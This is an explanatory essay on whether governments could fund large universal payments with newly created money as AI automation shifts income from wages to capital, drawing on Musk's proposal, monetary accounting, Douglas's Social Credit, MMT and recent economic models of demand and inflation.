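# Can Governments Create Money to Share the Output of Automation?

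## What is being proposed, and how would new money reach people?

On April 17, 2026, Elon Musk, the chief executive of Tesla and SpaceX, proposed that the US government send checks to everyone as a remedy for unemployment caused by artificial intelligence (AI). The proposal is a variant of universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Musk calls his version "universal high income" because he wants the payments to be large. He expects them to cause no inflation because he thinks AI and robots will increase output faster than the money supply grows. If he is right, a government might be able to create the money for the payments instead of taxing or borrowing. Economists call it monetary financing when a state pays for spending or transfers with money it creates and intends to leave in circulation. They call it helicopter money when the new money goes straight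 to the public.

International Business Times' *Elon Musk Advocates Universal High Income Government Checks Amid AI Job Displacement* (2026) quotes Musk's two-sentence post in full. He called "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. He predicted that AI and robotics would produce "goods & services far in excess of the increase in the money supply", and concluded that there would be no inflation. He did not say how large the checks would be or where the money would come from.

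### The problem behind the proposal

Most income today comes from wages. The rest goes to the owners of capital, meaning machines, buildings, software, land and company shares. Economists call this part of national income the capital share. If machines take over much of the work, the capital share may rise. People who own little and live on their wages could then lose purchasing power (the goods and services their money can buy) while the economy grows.

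Suppose an economy produces 100 units of goods a year, with 60 going to workers as wages and 40 to owners. If automation doubles output to 200 units and raises the owners' share from 40% to 80%, workers get 40 units, a third less than before. If the owners' share rises only to 60%, workers get 80 units, which is more than before, though their share of output falls from 60% to 40%. These figures are invented, and it is hard to know which case is closer to what AI will bring.

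Musk's argument is mostly about the growth in output. The investor Vinod Khosla shares much of Musk's optimism about the technology, but when Musk predicted in July 2026 that money would not matter by 2036, Khosla replied that this would hold "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk’s vision of a post-money future got mocked*, interprets Khosla as treating the production and distribution of abundance as separate problems, where solving one does not guarantee solving the other. Government checks are an answer to the distribution problem.

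### What money is

To understand what creating money for the checks would mean, it helps to know what money is now. *Money in the modern economy* (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), an introduction written for the Bank of England, describes money as a kind of IOU that everyone trusts other people to accept. A banknote is an IOU from the central bank to whoever holds it. A bank deposit is an IOU from a commercial bank to its customer. Reserves are IOUs from the central bank to commercial banks, held as balances in the banks' accounts at the central bank. Banks use reserves to pay one another, but households cannot hold them.

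Economists measure money in two ways. Base money is the cash (notes and coins) and reserves that the state issues, while broad money is the cash and bank deposits that the public can spend.

Most of the money people spend is bank deposits. The companion article, *Money creation in the modern economy* (2014), reports that deposits made up 97% of broad money in the UK at the end of 2013. Commercial banks create most of these deposits by lending. When a bank grants a $200,000 mortgage, it records the loan as an asset and credits the borrower with a $200,000 deposit. This deposit is new money, not money taken from another customer's account, and it disappears when the borrower repays the loan. Banks can't create unlimited deposits, because they have to lend at a profit and satisfy regulators, and because the central bank influences how much people want to borrow by setting interest rates.

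Private lending produces most of the "money supply" in Musk's post, so the government does not now set its size. McLeay and colleagues explain that banks first decide how much to lend and then obtain the reserves they need. An extra dollar of base money therefore does not automatically turn into several dollars of deposits, contrary to what some textbooks suggest. UK figures support this account. Vlieghe (2020) compared the growth of base money and broad money over several decades in *Monetary policy and the Bank of England's balance sheet*, a speech he gave as a member of the committee that sets British interest rates. When the Bank of England increased reserves sharply after 2009, banks held more reserves, but broad money did not grow correspondingly.

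### One $1,000 payment, financed in three ways

A check to a household affects the balance sheets of the Treasury, the central bank (in the US, the Federal Reserve, or Fed), a commercial bank and the public. *How the Fed Changes the Size of Its Balance Sheet* (2017), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, explains bond purchases with simplified versions of these four balance sheets, which can also be used to explain checks.

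The Treasury keeps its cash in an account at the Fed. When it pays a household $1,000, the Fed subtracts $1,000 from the Treasury's account and adds $1,000 to the reserves of the household's bank. The bank then adds $1,000 to the household's deposit. These entries are the same however the government finances the payment, because the financing method only changes how the $1,000 got into the Treasury's account.

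**Tax.** A taxpayer sends the Treasury $1,000. The taxpayer's bank reduces their deposit by that amount, and the Fed moves $1,000 of reserves from the bank's account to the Treasury's. After the Treasury pays the $1,000 to a recipient, total deposits and total reserves return to their original levels, but $1,000 has moved from the taxpayer to the recipient.

If the Treasury funds a $1,000 check by selling a bond to a saver, the bank entries are the same as for the tax payment, but the saver is no poorer because they now own a $1,000 bond. After the check has gone out, deposits and reserves return to their original levels. The public as a whole is $1,000 richer on paper, and the Treasury owes $1,000 more, with interest. If a commercial bank buys the bond instead, no customer's deposit falls, so the check adds $1,000 to total deposits. Ordinary government borrowing can therefore increase broad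 money without any help from the central bank.

**New money.** The Fed creates $1,000 in the Treasury's account, so nobody pays a tax and no saver buys a bond. The Fed would normally record a matching asset, either a loan to the Treasury or a bond that the Treasury has sold to it. When the check goes out, the household's deposit and its bank's reserves each rise by $1,000, so broad money and base money are both $1,000 higher.

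| Change once the check has arrived | Tax | Bonds sold to savers | New money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient's deposit | +$1,000 | +$1,000 | +$1,000 |
| Everyone else's deposits | −$1,000 | −$1,000 | 0 |
| Bonds held by the public | 0 | +$1,000 | 0 |
| Total deposits | 0 | 0 | +$1,000 |
| Bank reserves | 0 | 0 | +$1,000 |
| Treasury's debt to the Fed | 0 | 0 | +$1,000 |

When the recipient spends the $1,000, the deposit moves to a shopkeeper's account and the reserves move to the shopkeeper's bank, but total deposits and total reserves stay the same. If the recipient withdraws banknotes, reserves turn into cash and base money doesn't change. Using the deposit to pay off a bank loan destroys it, but the reserves remain. To remove the reserves too, the government would have to collect more from taxes or bond sales than it spends, or the Fed would have to sell some of its assets.

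The payment can have costs even though nobody's account goes down in the new-money column. If the extra spending pushes prices up, everyone who holds money loses some purchasing power. The state may also have to pay interest on the new reserves. Congress prohibits the Fed from buying securities directly from the Treasury, as the New York Fed economists told a reader of their post, so the simple version in the table would probably need a new law.

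### How this differs from quantitative easing

The Fed can also produce the balance sheets in the new-money column by buying the Treasury's bond later. Suppose the Treasury sells the bond to a saver and sends out the check, and a month later the Fed buys the bond from the saver with newly created reserves. The saver then has a deposit again, the banks have $1,000 more in reserves, and the Fed holds a claim on the Treasury.

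Very large purchases of this kind are called quantitative easing (QE). Central banks have used QE since the 2008 financial crisis to lower long-term interest rates when short-term rates could fall no further, and they generally deny that it is monetary financing. Economics Observatory's *Quantitative easing and monetary financing* (2020) gives the usual reasons. The central bank buys from existing bondholders, so the government receives nothing directly. The central bank can also sell the bonds later or let them mature, whereas monetary financing would fund deficits permanently. The article acknowledges that some people would call QE implicit monetary financing if the central bank seemed unlikely ever to reverse it.

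Who receives the money also matters, perhaps more than the legal form. A pension fund that sells a bond to the central bank gets a deposit but gives up an asset of the same value, and it will probably use the deposit to buy another asset. A household that gets a check gives up nothing and may well spend the money on groceries or rent. VoxEU's *What price to pay for monetary financing of budget deficits* draws this contrast, explaining that money that finances a deficit flows into the real economy through the government's budget. Each check adds to deposits directly, so the weak response of broad money to QE in Britain is a poor guide to what helicopter money would do.

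Vlieghe thinks monetary financing should be defined by who makes the decision and with what objective, because the central bank's books can't identify it. A central bank that buys bonds to hit its inflation target will stop or reverse its purchases when inflation threatens, while one that must fund the government may not be able to. Central bank money equaled about 12% of UK government debt before the financial crisis, 26% in April 2020 and 42% in Japan, with no clear threshold at which it became monetary financing. Permanence is also hard to use as a test, because the Bank of England had expected to reverse its early purchases within some years and by 2020 had not begun. Even direct lending to the government can be innocuous. The British Treasury drew roughly £20 billion from its overdraft at the Bank of England in 2008 and repaid it after four months.

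Vlieghe was defending his own institution's purchases, so he had reason to favor this test. But the point about the books seems correct, and it makes Musk's checks fairly easy to classify. If the government promised everyone a permanent income and relied on new money to pay it, the purpose of that money would be to fund the government, which would make it monetary financing even if the Fed bought all the bonds from private investors.

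### Did Musk propose printing money?

The April post doesn't make clear whether the government would create money to pay for the checks. The federal government already sends checks to retired people and pays for them mainly with a tax on wages, so a federal check doesn't have to involve new money. Musk's reference to an "increase in the money supply" suggests money creation, but he could have meant that borrowing or bank lending would expand the money supply.

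Musk returned to the idea in June, after Vice President JD Vance confirmed the government's interest in owning part of the leading AI companies. "Better just to send money directly to the people from the Treasury," Musk wrote. *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy* (Mullick, 2026) describes the post as having no funding mechanism. BB.LV's *Elon Musk Proposed Giving Money to People* (2026) interprets it as a proposal to distribute money from the federal budget, which is a different policy from creating new money if taxes fund that budget.

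Musk was more explicit in July. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), the editor Zanny Minton Beddoes asked whether higher taxes on capital should fund a universal income. Musk answered that the Treasury should simply issue checks. She asked where the revenue would come from, and warned of inflation. He replied that "you create money in the database", and that prices would fall as long as the quantity of money grew more slowly than the output of goods and services. (The philosopher Karl Widerquist, a longtime writer on UBI, had already called the April version of this claim possible but "naïve, oversimplified, wishful thinking".)

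Even after that interview, Barrington (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* that Musk had not laid out a funding mechanism, an amount, eligibility rules or a timetable. This is a little too strict on funding, because Musk did name newly created money as the source. He left open who would create it, how much, and whether taxes would cover part of the cost. An earlier plan would have funded checks from spending cuts instead. In February 2025, President Trump considered giving Americans 20% of the savings from DOGE, the cost-cutting campaign that Musk then led. Each tax-paying household would have received up to $5,000 if the campaign saved $2 trillion.

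The ambiguity has made the argument over the April post hard to follow. In a reply quoted in eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment* (2026), the economist Sanjeev Sanyal warned that universal high income "will bankrupt any government that attempts it". That is a serious worry if the government has to tax or borrow to pay for the checks. It applies less to a government that creates its own currency, which cannot run out of dollars but can make them worth much less.

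### Enough for everyone, or more equal shares?

It is also unclear what the checks are for. When users on X asked how everybody could afford luxuries, Musk replied that "everyone can have a penthouse if they want", because output would be several orders of magnitude higher than today's. This is a promise about absolute purchasing power, the quantity of goods and services each person can buy. It would be compatible with almost any degree of inequality, since a person could live far better than today on a thousandth of one percent of what the richest receive.

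Relative purchasing power is a person's share of total spending, which determines their share of total output. It matters to people who object to inequality itself, or to the influence that comes with great wealth. It also matters for anything whose supply doesn't grow with the rest of the economy. A building has only one top floor, and if several people want to live there, the one able to spend the most will usually get it, even if the others have become rich too.

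The two aims require payments of different sizes. In the harsher example above, automation doubled output to 200 units and cut the workers' portion from 60 units to 40. To give workers as much as they had before, the government would have to move 20 units to them, or 10% of output. Restoring their old share of 60% would take 80 units, or 40% of output. In the milder example, workers end up with 80 units, so they would need no payment to have as much as before, but restoring their share would still take 40 units.

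If the economy is already producing all it can, those units have to come from what the owners would otherwise have received, whether the government uses taxes, bonds or new money. The economist Ioana Marinescu doubts that people who benefit from AI will accept this. She told Fortune she worries they will ask afterwards why they should "pay for all these people's problems" (repeated in Rogelberg, 2026, *Despite his new trillionaire status*).

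## Why do some people think automation calls for new money?

The checks have to come at the owners' expense only if the economy is already producing all it can. Many advocates of new money think factories and machines could produce much more, and that output stays low because the public can't afford to buy more. If so, new money would lead factories to produce more goods, and the owners of the machines would give up nothing.

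### Douglas and the A+B theorem

Clifford Hugh Douglas, a British engineer, made this argument a century before Musk. His movement, Social Credit, had a large following between the world wars, and a party named after it won power in Alberta, Canada, in 1935. In *Credit-Power and Democracy*, Douglas (1920) repeated an American engineer's estimate that US industry was running at about 5% efficiency. He reasoned that if 75% was attainable, Americans could produce the same goods by working about thirty minutes a day instead of eight hours. But he argued that people who worked for thirty minutes would not earn enough to buy the goods, so the saving in labor could never happen under the wage system.

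Douglas's explanation for this became known as the A+B theorem. He divided a firm's payments into two groups. Group A goes to individuals as wages, salaries and dividends. Group B goes to other organizations for materials, bank charges and other outside costs. The firm has to recover both groups in its prices, so its product costs at least A + B, but the individuals it pays have received only A. The remaining B must therefore come from elsewhere, and Douglas thought it came from bank loans and exports. He expected the gap to widen as industry mechanized, because B would grow relative to A.

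A chain of three firms shows how the theorem works and what is wrong with it. Each month a farm sells wheat to a mill, the mill sells flour to a bakery, and the bakery sells bread to the public.

| Firm | Paid to other firms (B) | Paid to individuals (A) | Price of its product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farm | $0 | $40 | $40 |
| Mill | $40 | $30 | $70 |
| Bakery | $70 | $30 | $100 |

The standard objection to the theorem is that payments between businesses also become people's income. The bakery charges $100 for its bread and pays individuals only $30, but the $70 it paid for flour has already become income for people at the mill ($30) and the farm ($40). Individuals have therefore received $100 in total, the price of the bread. Pullen and Smith (1994), in *Major Douglas and the Banks*, report that academic economists have rejected the theorem almost universally because of this objection.

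Douglas anticipated this objection. He agreed that the B payments had once been wages and dividends, but thought this irrelevant because people had received them earlier and the economy is always in motion. By the time the bread is on sale, the farm workers may have spent the $40 they earned from growing its wheat, but the farm is now paying them another $40 to grow wheat for later bread. If production is steady, the three firms together pay out $100 in the same month that the bakery sells $100 of bread.

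Timing matters when production changes. If the farm stops planting, its workers earn nothing this month, while the mill and the bakery carry on with wheat and flour they already have. Individuals then receive only $60, and the bakery still has $100 of bread to sell. This is a real shortage of demand, but it comes from the farm's decision to cut back, and it reverses when the farm starts planting again and pays wages before there is any new bread. Douglas seems to have described a recession rather than the permanent flaw in the price system he believed he had found.

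The theorem has a somewhat better version. Suppose the bakery charges $110 for its bread and sets aside the extra $10 to replace its oven in a few years. No individual receives that $10 now. John Maynard Keynes, the economist who did most to explain depressions as shortages of demand, thought Douglas would have been "nearer the truth" if he had limited his B payments to provisions of this kind. Pullen and Smith also quote his objection that new investment elsewhere might offset these provisions. If another firm spends $10 on equipment this month, the people who make the equipment have $10 to spend on bread. So accounting alone can't show that there is a shortage, because that depends on whether businesses and households together want to set aside more than others want to invest.

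### The national dividend

Douglas wanted the state to fill the gap with a national dividend, and one of his arguments for it doesn't depend on the theorem. He regarded the industrial machine as a "common heritage" built up by generations of mostly forgotten people, so he thought everyone had a claim to part of its output. He called the dividend "the logical successor to the wage" because someone in authority can take away a wage, whereas a dividend is owed. People who want to share the returns to AI make much the same argument today.

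Douglas (1924), in *Social Credit*, estimated that the world's production needed no more than 25% of the available labor. The revised edition of 1933 ends with a draft scheme for Scotland. The government would estimate the value of all the country's capital, including the earning power of its people, and distribute new credit worth 1% of the total each year. Douglas expected this to give a family more than £300 a year. The dividend was not quite a UBI, because it excluded people whose other income was more than four times the dividend, and for the first five years anyone who refused work in their usual trade could lose it.

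Douglas combined the dividend with a discount on prices. A shopper would pay the full price, take the receipt to a bank and get at least 25% back. The Scottish treasury would then reimburse the bank with new credit. Douglas hoped this would add to purchasing power without inflation, which he called "the very core of the evil". The discount would probably raise output if factories were idle. If they were already busy, shoppers would use their refunds to bid for the same goods, and only the scheme's agreed profit margins would hold prices down.

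Keynes gave Douglas some credit for at least noticing the problem of demand, but ranked him as a private, not a major, in an "army of heretics". Douglas's later writing further damaged his reputation. Pullen and Smith report that by the 1940s he was writing less about A + B and more about a supposed conspiracy of Jewish financiers to rule the world.

### Resources, not revenue

The economist Abba Lerner made a more defensible case for creating money in a 1943 essay on what he called functional finance. He wanted governments to judge their budgets by their effect on the economy and stop treating a balanced budget as a goal. If the economy could produce $200 worth of goods at current prices but people are spending only $150, the government should spend more or tax less until the difference disappears. If people are trying to spend $250, it should spend less or tax more. Lerner thought governments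 should tax only when they want the public to spend less, and borrow only when they want it to hold more bonds and less money. They could print any other money they needed.

Modern Monetary Theory (MMT), which the economist Stephanie Kelton popularized in *The Deficit Myth* (2020), builds on Lerner. Its supporters argue that a government can't run out of its own currency, so its spending is limited only by the supply of idle workers, machines and materials it can buy. On this view, a government could refuse a basic income for lack of goods, but never for lack of dollars. Many MMT economists, however, prefer a job guarantee, under which the government would hire anyone who wants work at a fixed wage. It directs spending to people who are out of work, while a basic income also goes to people who have jobs.

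Automation complicates Lerner's rule. In an ordinary recession, high unemployment is good evidence that the economy could produce more, because firms can hire the unemployed. If AI does most of the work, millions of people might be out of a job while every data center and robot runs at full capacity. New money would then raise prices despite the unemployment. A government following Lerner would have to look for idle machines, unsold goods and unused energy rather than unemployed workers.

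### Crocker and Brown on shrinking wages

Geoff Crocker, a British writer on technology and economics, combined these ideas in *Basic Income and Sovereign Money* (2020). He argues that technology raises output while wages buy a shrinking share of it, so households borrow to keep buying, and their debts eventually cause a crisis like that of 2008. He proposes that the state pay a basic income with new money that nobody has to repay. He calls this sovereign money, a term that others reserve for a wider reform that would bar banks from creating deposits by lending.

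Crocker's argument doesn't depend on the mistake in the A+B theorem. A falling wage share alone proves little, since the rest of the income goes to owners, who can also buy things. But household debt is a clue to what owners do with their income. If they would rather lend it than spend it, and workers can keep buying only by borrowing from them, demand may stay strong until workers can't borrow any more.

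Ellen Brown, an attorney who founded the Public Banking Institute, applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2026 series of articles. She supports Musk's universal high income but wants the Treasury to issue the money itself, free of interest, instead of going through the Federal Reserve. Her main claim is that inflation is the wrong worry because machines need no food, clothing or medical care, so an automated economy will have "too little money chasing too many goods". She expects firms to lose their customers, lay off workers and go bankrupt unless the government gives the public more to spend. She quotes another post in which Musk wrote that if AI greatly increases output, the government must issue dollars "or there will be massive disinflation". That is a stronger claim than his April prediction that the checks would do no harm.

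Brown's argument doesn't distinguish between two reasons why prices might fall, lower production costs and lower total spending. If automation halves the cost of making a chair, a firm can sell twice as many chairs at half the price and take in as much money as before, so it has no reason to go bankrupt. The spiral she describes requires total spending to fall. Machines don't buy goods, but that doesn't show that spending will fall, because their owners receive the income and may spend it.

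She also argues that the world can never repay its debts, because a bank that makes a loan creates the principal but not the interest. This is close to Douglas's mistake. When a baker pays $5 in interest, the bank can use it to pay an employee, the employee can buy bread, and the baker can put the same $5 toward the loan. (Brown doesn't assume that output is unlimited: according to HoweStreet's *AI Abundance, Part 3* (2026), the earlier articles in the series consider how shortages of energy and resources could restrict it.)

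### Would firms automate away their own customers?

All these writers except Lerner and his followers assume that automation leaves too little demand. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) state this assumption most carefully in *The AI Layoff Trap*. They ask why firms would keep replacing workers if every firm could see that the layoffs were shrinking its market. They answer that when one firm lays off workers, other firms lose most of the resulting sales, an effect called a demand externality.

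In their example, a firm saves $70 by replacing a worker who earns $100 with an AI system that costs $30. The worker finds other income worth 30% of the old wage, so loses $70. The worker would have spent half of that on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35 of sales. If ten firms share the market equally, the firm that automated loses only $3.50 of this, and its rivals lose the other $31.50.

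Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. The firm in the example will keep automating until the cost of adapting the next task reaches $66.50 (the $70 saving minus its $3.50 share of the lost sales). If the ten firms decided together to maximize their total profits, they would stop at $35, so acting separately they automate almost twice as much as is best for them. In general, if *s* is the saving per task, *ℓ* the lost sales, *N* the number of firms and *k* the rate at which adaptation costs rise, each firm automates a share (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the best share for all of them together is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. The excess grows with the number of firms and is zero for a monopolist.

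With more expensive AI, the firms can do worse than if they had never automated. Suppose the AI costs $70, so the saving is only $30, and adapting the tasks is free. A single firm still gains $26.50 per task by automating, but when all ten automate, each loses $35 of sales for every $30 it saves. Promising one another not to automate wouldn't help, because each firm gains by automating no matter what the others do.

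A UBI doesn't change this calculation. It adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates, so the next layoff is still worth $66.50. Paying for the UBI with new money wouldn't change that. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales lost by rivals, would correct the incentive. They caution that they modeled only an unconditional UBI paid out of general revenue. Payments only to people who have lost their jobs would replace some of the lost spending and so reduce the externality. They also note that even an ordinary UBI would raise living standards and support firms' sales, though it wouldn't slow layoffs.

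I think most economists would say the paper gives weaker support than it might seem to the idea that an automated economy can't sell what it makes. In the model, the firms' revenue shrinks, but the price always falls until buyers have taken the whole output.

The baseline version also assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products and leaves out what the AI supplier does with its fee.

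These omissions matter for the same reason that the farm and the mill mattered in Douglas's case. When a $30 AI system replaces a $100 wage, the owner keeps $70 and the AI supplier gets $30, so the full $100 is still available to spend. In an extension of the model, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas let owners spend part of their savings. Owners who spent half of the $70 would replace the entire $35 of lost sales. With the $70 AI system, owners would save only $30 and could not replace the $35 themselves, but the supplier would have $70 to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas rightly note that laid-off workers cut their spending in every industry, and they believe that looking at one industry therefore understates the danger. But owners and suppliers can also spend their gains in every industry.

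### What owners do with their income

In February 2026, Citrini Research published a widely read scenario for 2028 in which owners do not spend enough. As Brady (2026) summarizes it, white-collar workers lose their jobs, the owners of computing power grow enormously rich, and the result is "Ghost GDP", output that appears in national statistics while consumer demand suffers.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas works out what it would take for an economy to shrink in this way. He imagines an island with 100 workers and 10 owners, where everyone lives on fish and coconuts. Machines take over all the work, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day. The machines could produce 10,000 units a day, but the owners want only 200, so the rest of the capacity goes unused.

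Imas also gives a numerical example for a larger economy. Output starts at 100, and labor receives 60% of income. Workers spend 90 cents of each extra dollar, and owners spend 20 cents. AI then cuts labor's share to 5% and prices by 30%. The amount people consume regardless of income rises from 38 to 40 because goods are cheaper, but output falls to about 52 because far more income now goes to owners, who save most of it.

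This calculation leaves out investment. If owners use their savings to build data centers or factories, that spending is demand too. In a version of the example with investment, owners would have to raise investment from 15% of output to more than 50% to keep output at 100. Normally, when people want to save more than firms want to invest, interest rates fall and encourage borrowing. But rates can't fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. If rates reach that floor and investment is still too low, output falls, in this example to about 37.

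Imas doubts that any of this will happen. Labor's share of income would have to collapse, but he expects people to keep some advantages over machines for a long time. The wealthy would also have to run out of things to want, but people have kept inventing new things to buy, such as air conditioning and foreign travel. And governments would have to do nothing while it happened. He does expect weak demand to slow growth somewhat.

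He defended this view alongside fellow economist Phil Trammell in a June 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. They were answering Citrini's scenario, not *The AI Layoff Trap*. For the economy to shrink, Imas said, the rich would have to reach a hard limit on their consumption and decline to invest the money they didn't spend. Patel found it hard to imagine a world with human-level AI in which nobody wanted to build more data centers. Trammell considered the conditions so implausible that he had at first wondered why Imas wrote the essay. Imas replied that he wrote it to show how implausible they were.

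Their argument about investment is persuasive while AI is advancing quickly and returns on new equipment are high. Imas's comparison with the 1930s is weaker. He said technology did not advance during the Great Depression, whereas AI is creating abundance. But the economic historian Alexander Field has argued that the 1930s were the most technologically progressive decade of the twentieth century in the US. If Field is right, an economy can become much better at producing things and still suffer a severe shortage of demand, at least for some years.

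### When the shortage is real

New money can raise output when the people who receive most of the income want to hold money instead of buying goods or new equipment, and interest rates are already too low for the central bank to change this by cutting them. In Imas's example without investment, if the government gave workers about 41 units of new money a year, they would spend nine-tenths of it, and output would return to 100. Nobody would have to consume less. Tax-financed payments could also restore output, but they would have to be about 52 units, because the owners who paid the tax would spend a little less.

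In this example, households add 41 units to their savings each year, exactly as much as the government issues. The new money doesn't push up prices because it keeps ending up with people who don't want to spend it. But if they later decide to spend those savings, the government may have to tax some of the money away or accept inflation.

If interest rates are well above their floor, the central bank can respond to weak demand by cutting them, and the case for new money is much weaker. If owners are already spending or investing everything they receive, there is no shortage of demand, however poor the workers are. For example, if the island's owners set every machine to building rockets, output is at its maximum but the workers still have nothing to eat. The government can print money for the workers to buy fish, but some machines must then stop building rockets to supply it.

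The rocket case seems the better guide to an AI boom. Owners of AI companies have so far been eager to build more capacity, and in the interview with Patel, Imas saw hardly any effect of AI on US employment beyond slightly weaker hiring of junior software developers. A slump could still bring about the idle-machine case for a time, particularly if layoffs came quickly and investors lost confidence at the same time. But a permanent income for everyone would have to continue after the slump, when the goods it bought would again come out of somebody else's share.

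## How much money could be issued before prices rise?

Even when every machine is busy, a growing economy can absorb some new money. If output doubles and prices stay the same, people buy twice as many dollars' worth of goods, and most will want to hold more money. A government could issue that extra money without raising prices. Whether Musk's checks would cause inflation depends on how much extra money people want to hold and how much of it the government can create.

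### What Musk's claim gets right

Economists usually approach this question with the equation of exchange, MV = PY. M is the money stock, P is the price level and Y is real output, so PY is nominal GDP. V is velocity, the number of times a year that an average dollar pays for something in GDP. The equation is always true, because velocity is defined as nominal GDP divided by the money stock. Using it to predict inflation therefore requires an assumption about how velocity will behave.

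Suppose people hold $100, each dollar pays for goods twice a year, and the economy produces 200 units a year at $1 each. Output then grows by 30%, to 260 units. If money also grows by 30% and each dollar still pays for goods twice a year, people spend $260 and the price stays at $1. If money grows by only 20%, they spend $240 and the price falls to about 92 cents. In either case, Musk is right that there would be no inflation.

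His reasoning is ordinary monetarism, the school of economics that attributes inflation to the money supply. Milton Friedman, its best-known member, wrote that inflation requires a "more rapid increase in the quantity of money than in output". Fortune (2022) reports that Steve Hanke, a monetarist at Johns Hopkins University, often repeats this line. A monetarist who applied this rule consistently would object to the checks only if they made the money supply grow faster than output.

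The equation also supports part of Musk's later post, in which he said the government must issue dollars to avoid massive disinflation. Without new money, the price in the example falls to 77 cents. Statement's *Can AI Really Bring Back Cheap Money?* gives the usual argument against letting prices fall, which is that people who expect lower prices delay purchases, so firms sell less and cut production.

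But commercial banks also create money when they lend, and they would probably lend more in a boom. If firms borrow so much to build data centers that deposits grow by 30%, bank lending has already supplied all the money the larger economy needs, and any government checks would add more than it needs. Musk's post compares output with the whole increase in the money supply, but a government that wants to pay for checks with new money has to know how much of that increase it can issue itself.

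### Why velocity may change

Widerquist called Musk's prediction possible but naïve, and he objects mainly to relying on it "year-after-year-after-year". In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (Widerquist, 2026), he expects that people who gain from a UBI will at some point spend enough to push up prices. The government would then need to get wealthier people to spend less, and he thinks taxes are the best way to do that.

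The economist Peter Earle goes further and rejects comparing total output with total money. He argues in The American Spectator's *When Billionaires Abolish Economics* that prices are relative, and that new money reaches some markets before others. AI may make digital services very cheap without relieving shortages of energy infrastructure. This is a good reason to expect some prices to rise while others fall, which matters a lot to someone who spends most of a check on rent. It doesn't refute Musk's claim, though, because inflation is a change in the average price. If the money stock and velocity are fixed and output rises, that average has to fall.

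Earle also warns that sustained money creation can hold down borrowing costs and lead firms to start projects that later fail. This outcome seems more likely when new money enters through bank lending or bond purchases than when households receive it as checks.

A bigger problem for Musk is that velocity isn't fixed. For M2, a US measure of broad money that includes cash, most bank deposits and retail money-market funds, velocity fell from about 1.4 in 2019 to 1.1 in mid-2020, when households received government payments and had few chances to spend them. By 2024 it was back to about 1.4, a rise of roughly a quarter. If velocity in the example above rises from 2 to 2.4 while money grows by 20% and output by 30%, the price goes up by 11%, even though money has grown more slowly than output.

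People hold money because it is convenient, but they give up the interest they could earn elsewhere. When interest rates or expected inflation rise, holding money becomes more expensive, so people hold less of it and velocity rises. Technology can also raise velocity. An AI assistant that moved a household's idle deposits into an interest-paying fund every night would let the household buy the same things with a smaller bank balance. A guaranteed monthly check might raise velocity too, since people who are sure of next month's income need less money in reserve.

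Velocity can also fall, as it did for base money when the Bank of England bought bonds after 2009. In Imas's example of rich owners who don't spend, new money accumulates as savings and has no effect on prices. So a government could sometimes issue more money than output growth alone would allow, but it would be hard to know for how long.

### Spending before the goods exist

Musk's forecast could raise velocity if enough people believed it. A worker who expects to be rich in five years has less reason to save now, and a firm that expects a boom has reason to build before it starts. Both would spend more before output rises.

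*Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, simulates a US economy in which households and firms learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. They spend more immediately, so inflation rises and the Fed raises interest rates. If the gains arrive on time, the economy can produce more, inflation falls back toward the Fed's 2% target, and the Fed can cut rates.

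The results are worse if the Fed keeps its interest rate constant in anticipation of the gains. Inflation rises further at first, and it stays above target even after productivity has improved, because higher productivity makes investment more profitable and an interest rate that was neutral before now encourages too much borrowing. If the gains never arrive, output and investment growth drop sharply while inflation remains high. Faria-e-Castro and Ozkan did not model government checks, but checks sent before the extra goods were produced would add to spending when inflation was already rising.

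In a second model, the timing of the gains matters even when everyone predicts them correctly. *Is higher productivity inflationary or disinflationary?* (Ambrosino, Chan and Tenreyro, 2026) simulates a 10% rise in productivity in services such as restaurants and haircuts. A temporary rise lowers inflation for a while. A permanent rise that happens all at once lowers it less, because people who expect to stay richer also spend more. If a permanent rise happens gradually, spending increases before supply does, and inflation goes up.

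The pattern reverses for goods that countries trade. World markets largely set the prices of these goods, so a sudden improvement in making them raises wages at home instead of lowering prices. Workers spend the extra wages on services, whose supply can't grow as fast, so services become more expensive. If the improvement is gradual, the currency strengthens early and makes imports cheaper, which lowers inflation. Ambrosino and colleagues modeled a small open economy, so this result fits Britain better than the US, where an AI boom might well change world prices.

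Neither model considers growth as fast as Musk has in mind. Both assume a central bank that sets interest rates, and neither includes a government that creates money to pay for a permanent income. They still show that "more goods, so lower prices" leaves out demand. In the 1990s, for example, productivity grew quickly and inflation was low at first, but according to Ambrosino and colleagues, demand kept outrunning supply, and the Fed raised interest rates as inflation increased until the recession of 2001.

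Simone Lenzu, an economist at the New York Fed, gives a more favorable account of that decade in *AI's Macroeconomic Challenges and Promises* (Liberty Street Economics, 2026). He says Alan Greenspan, then the Fed's chair, was right that information technology was expanding what the economy could produce. But he adds that it may take years to tell whether an economy is overheating or its capacity is growing, because the data look the same in both cases. A government that issued as much money as it thought the economy could absorb would have the same difficulty.

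### What central bankers expect from AI

So far, AI seems to be adding to demand more clearly than to supply. Lenzu reports that in the third quarter of 2025, the largest US technology firms for the first time spent more on investment than they earned from operations. Six major AI firms committed about $300 billion to investment that year, and memory chips became much more expensive. He adds that firms have to reorganize and prepare their data before they benefit from AI, which can raise their costs for a time. He thinks the effect on inflation depends on whether AI raises productivity faster than adopting it raises costs.

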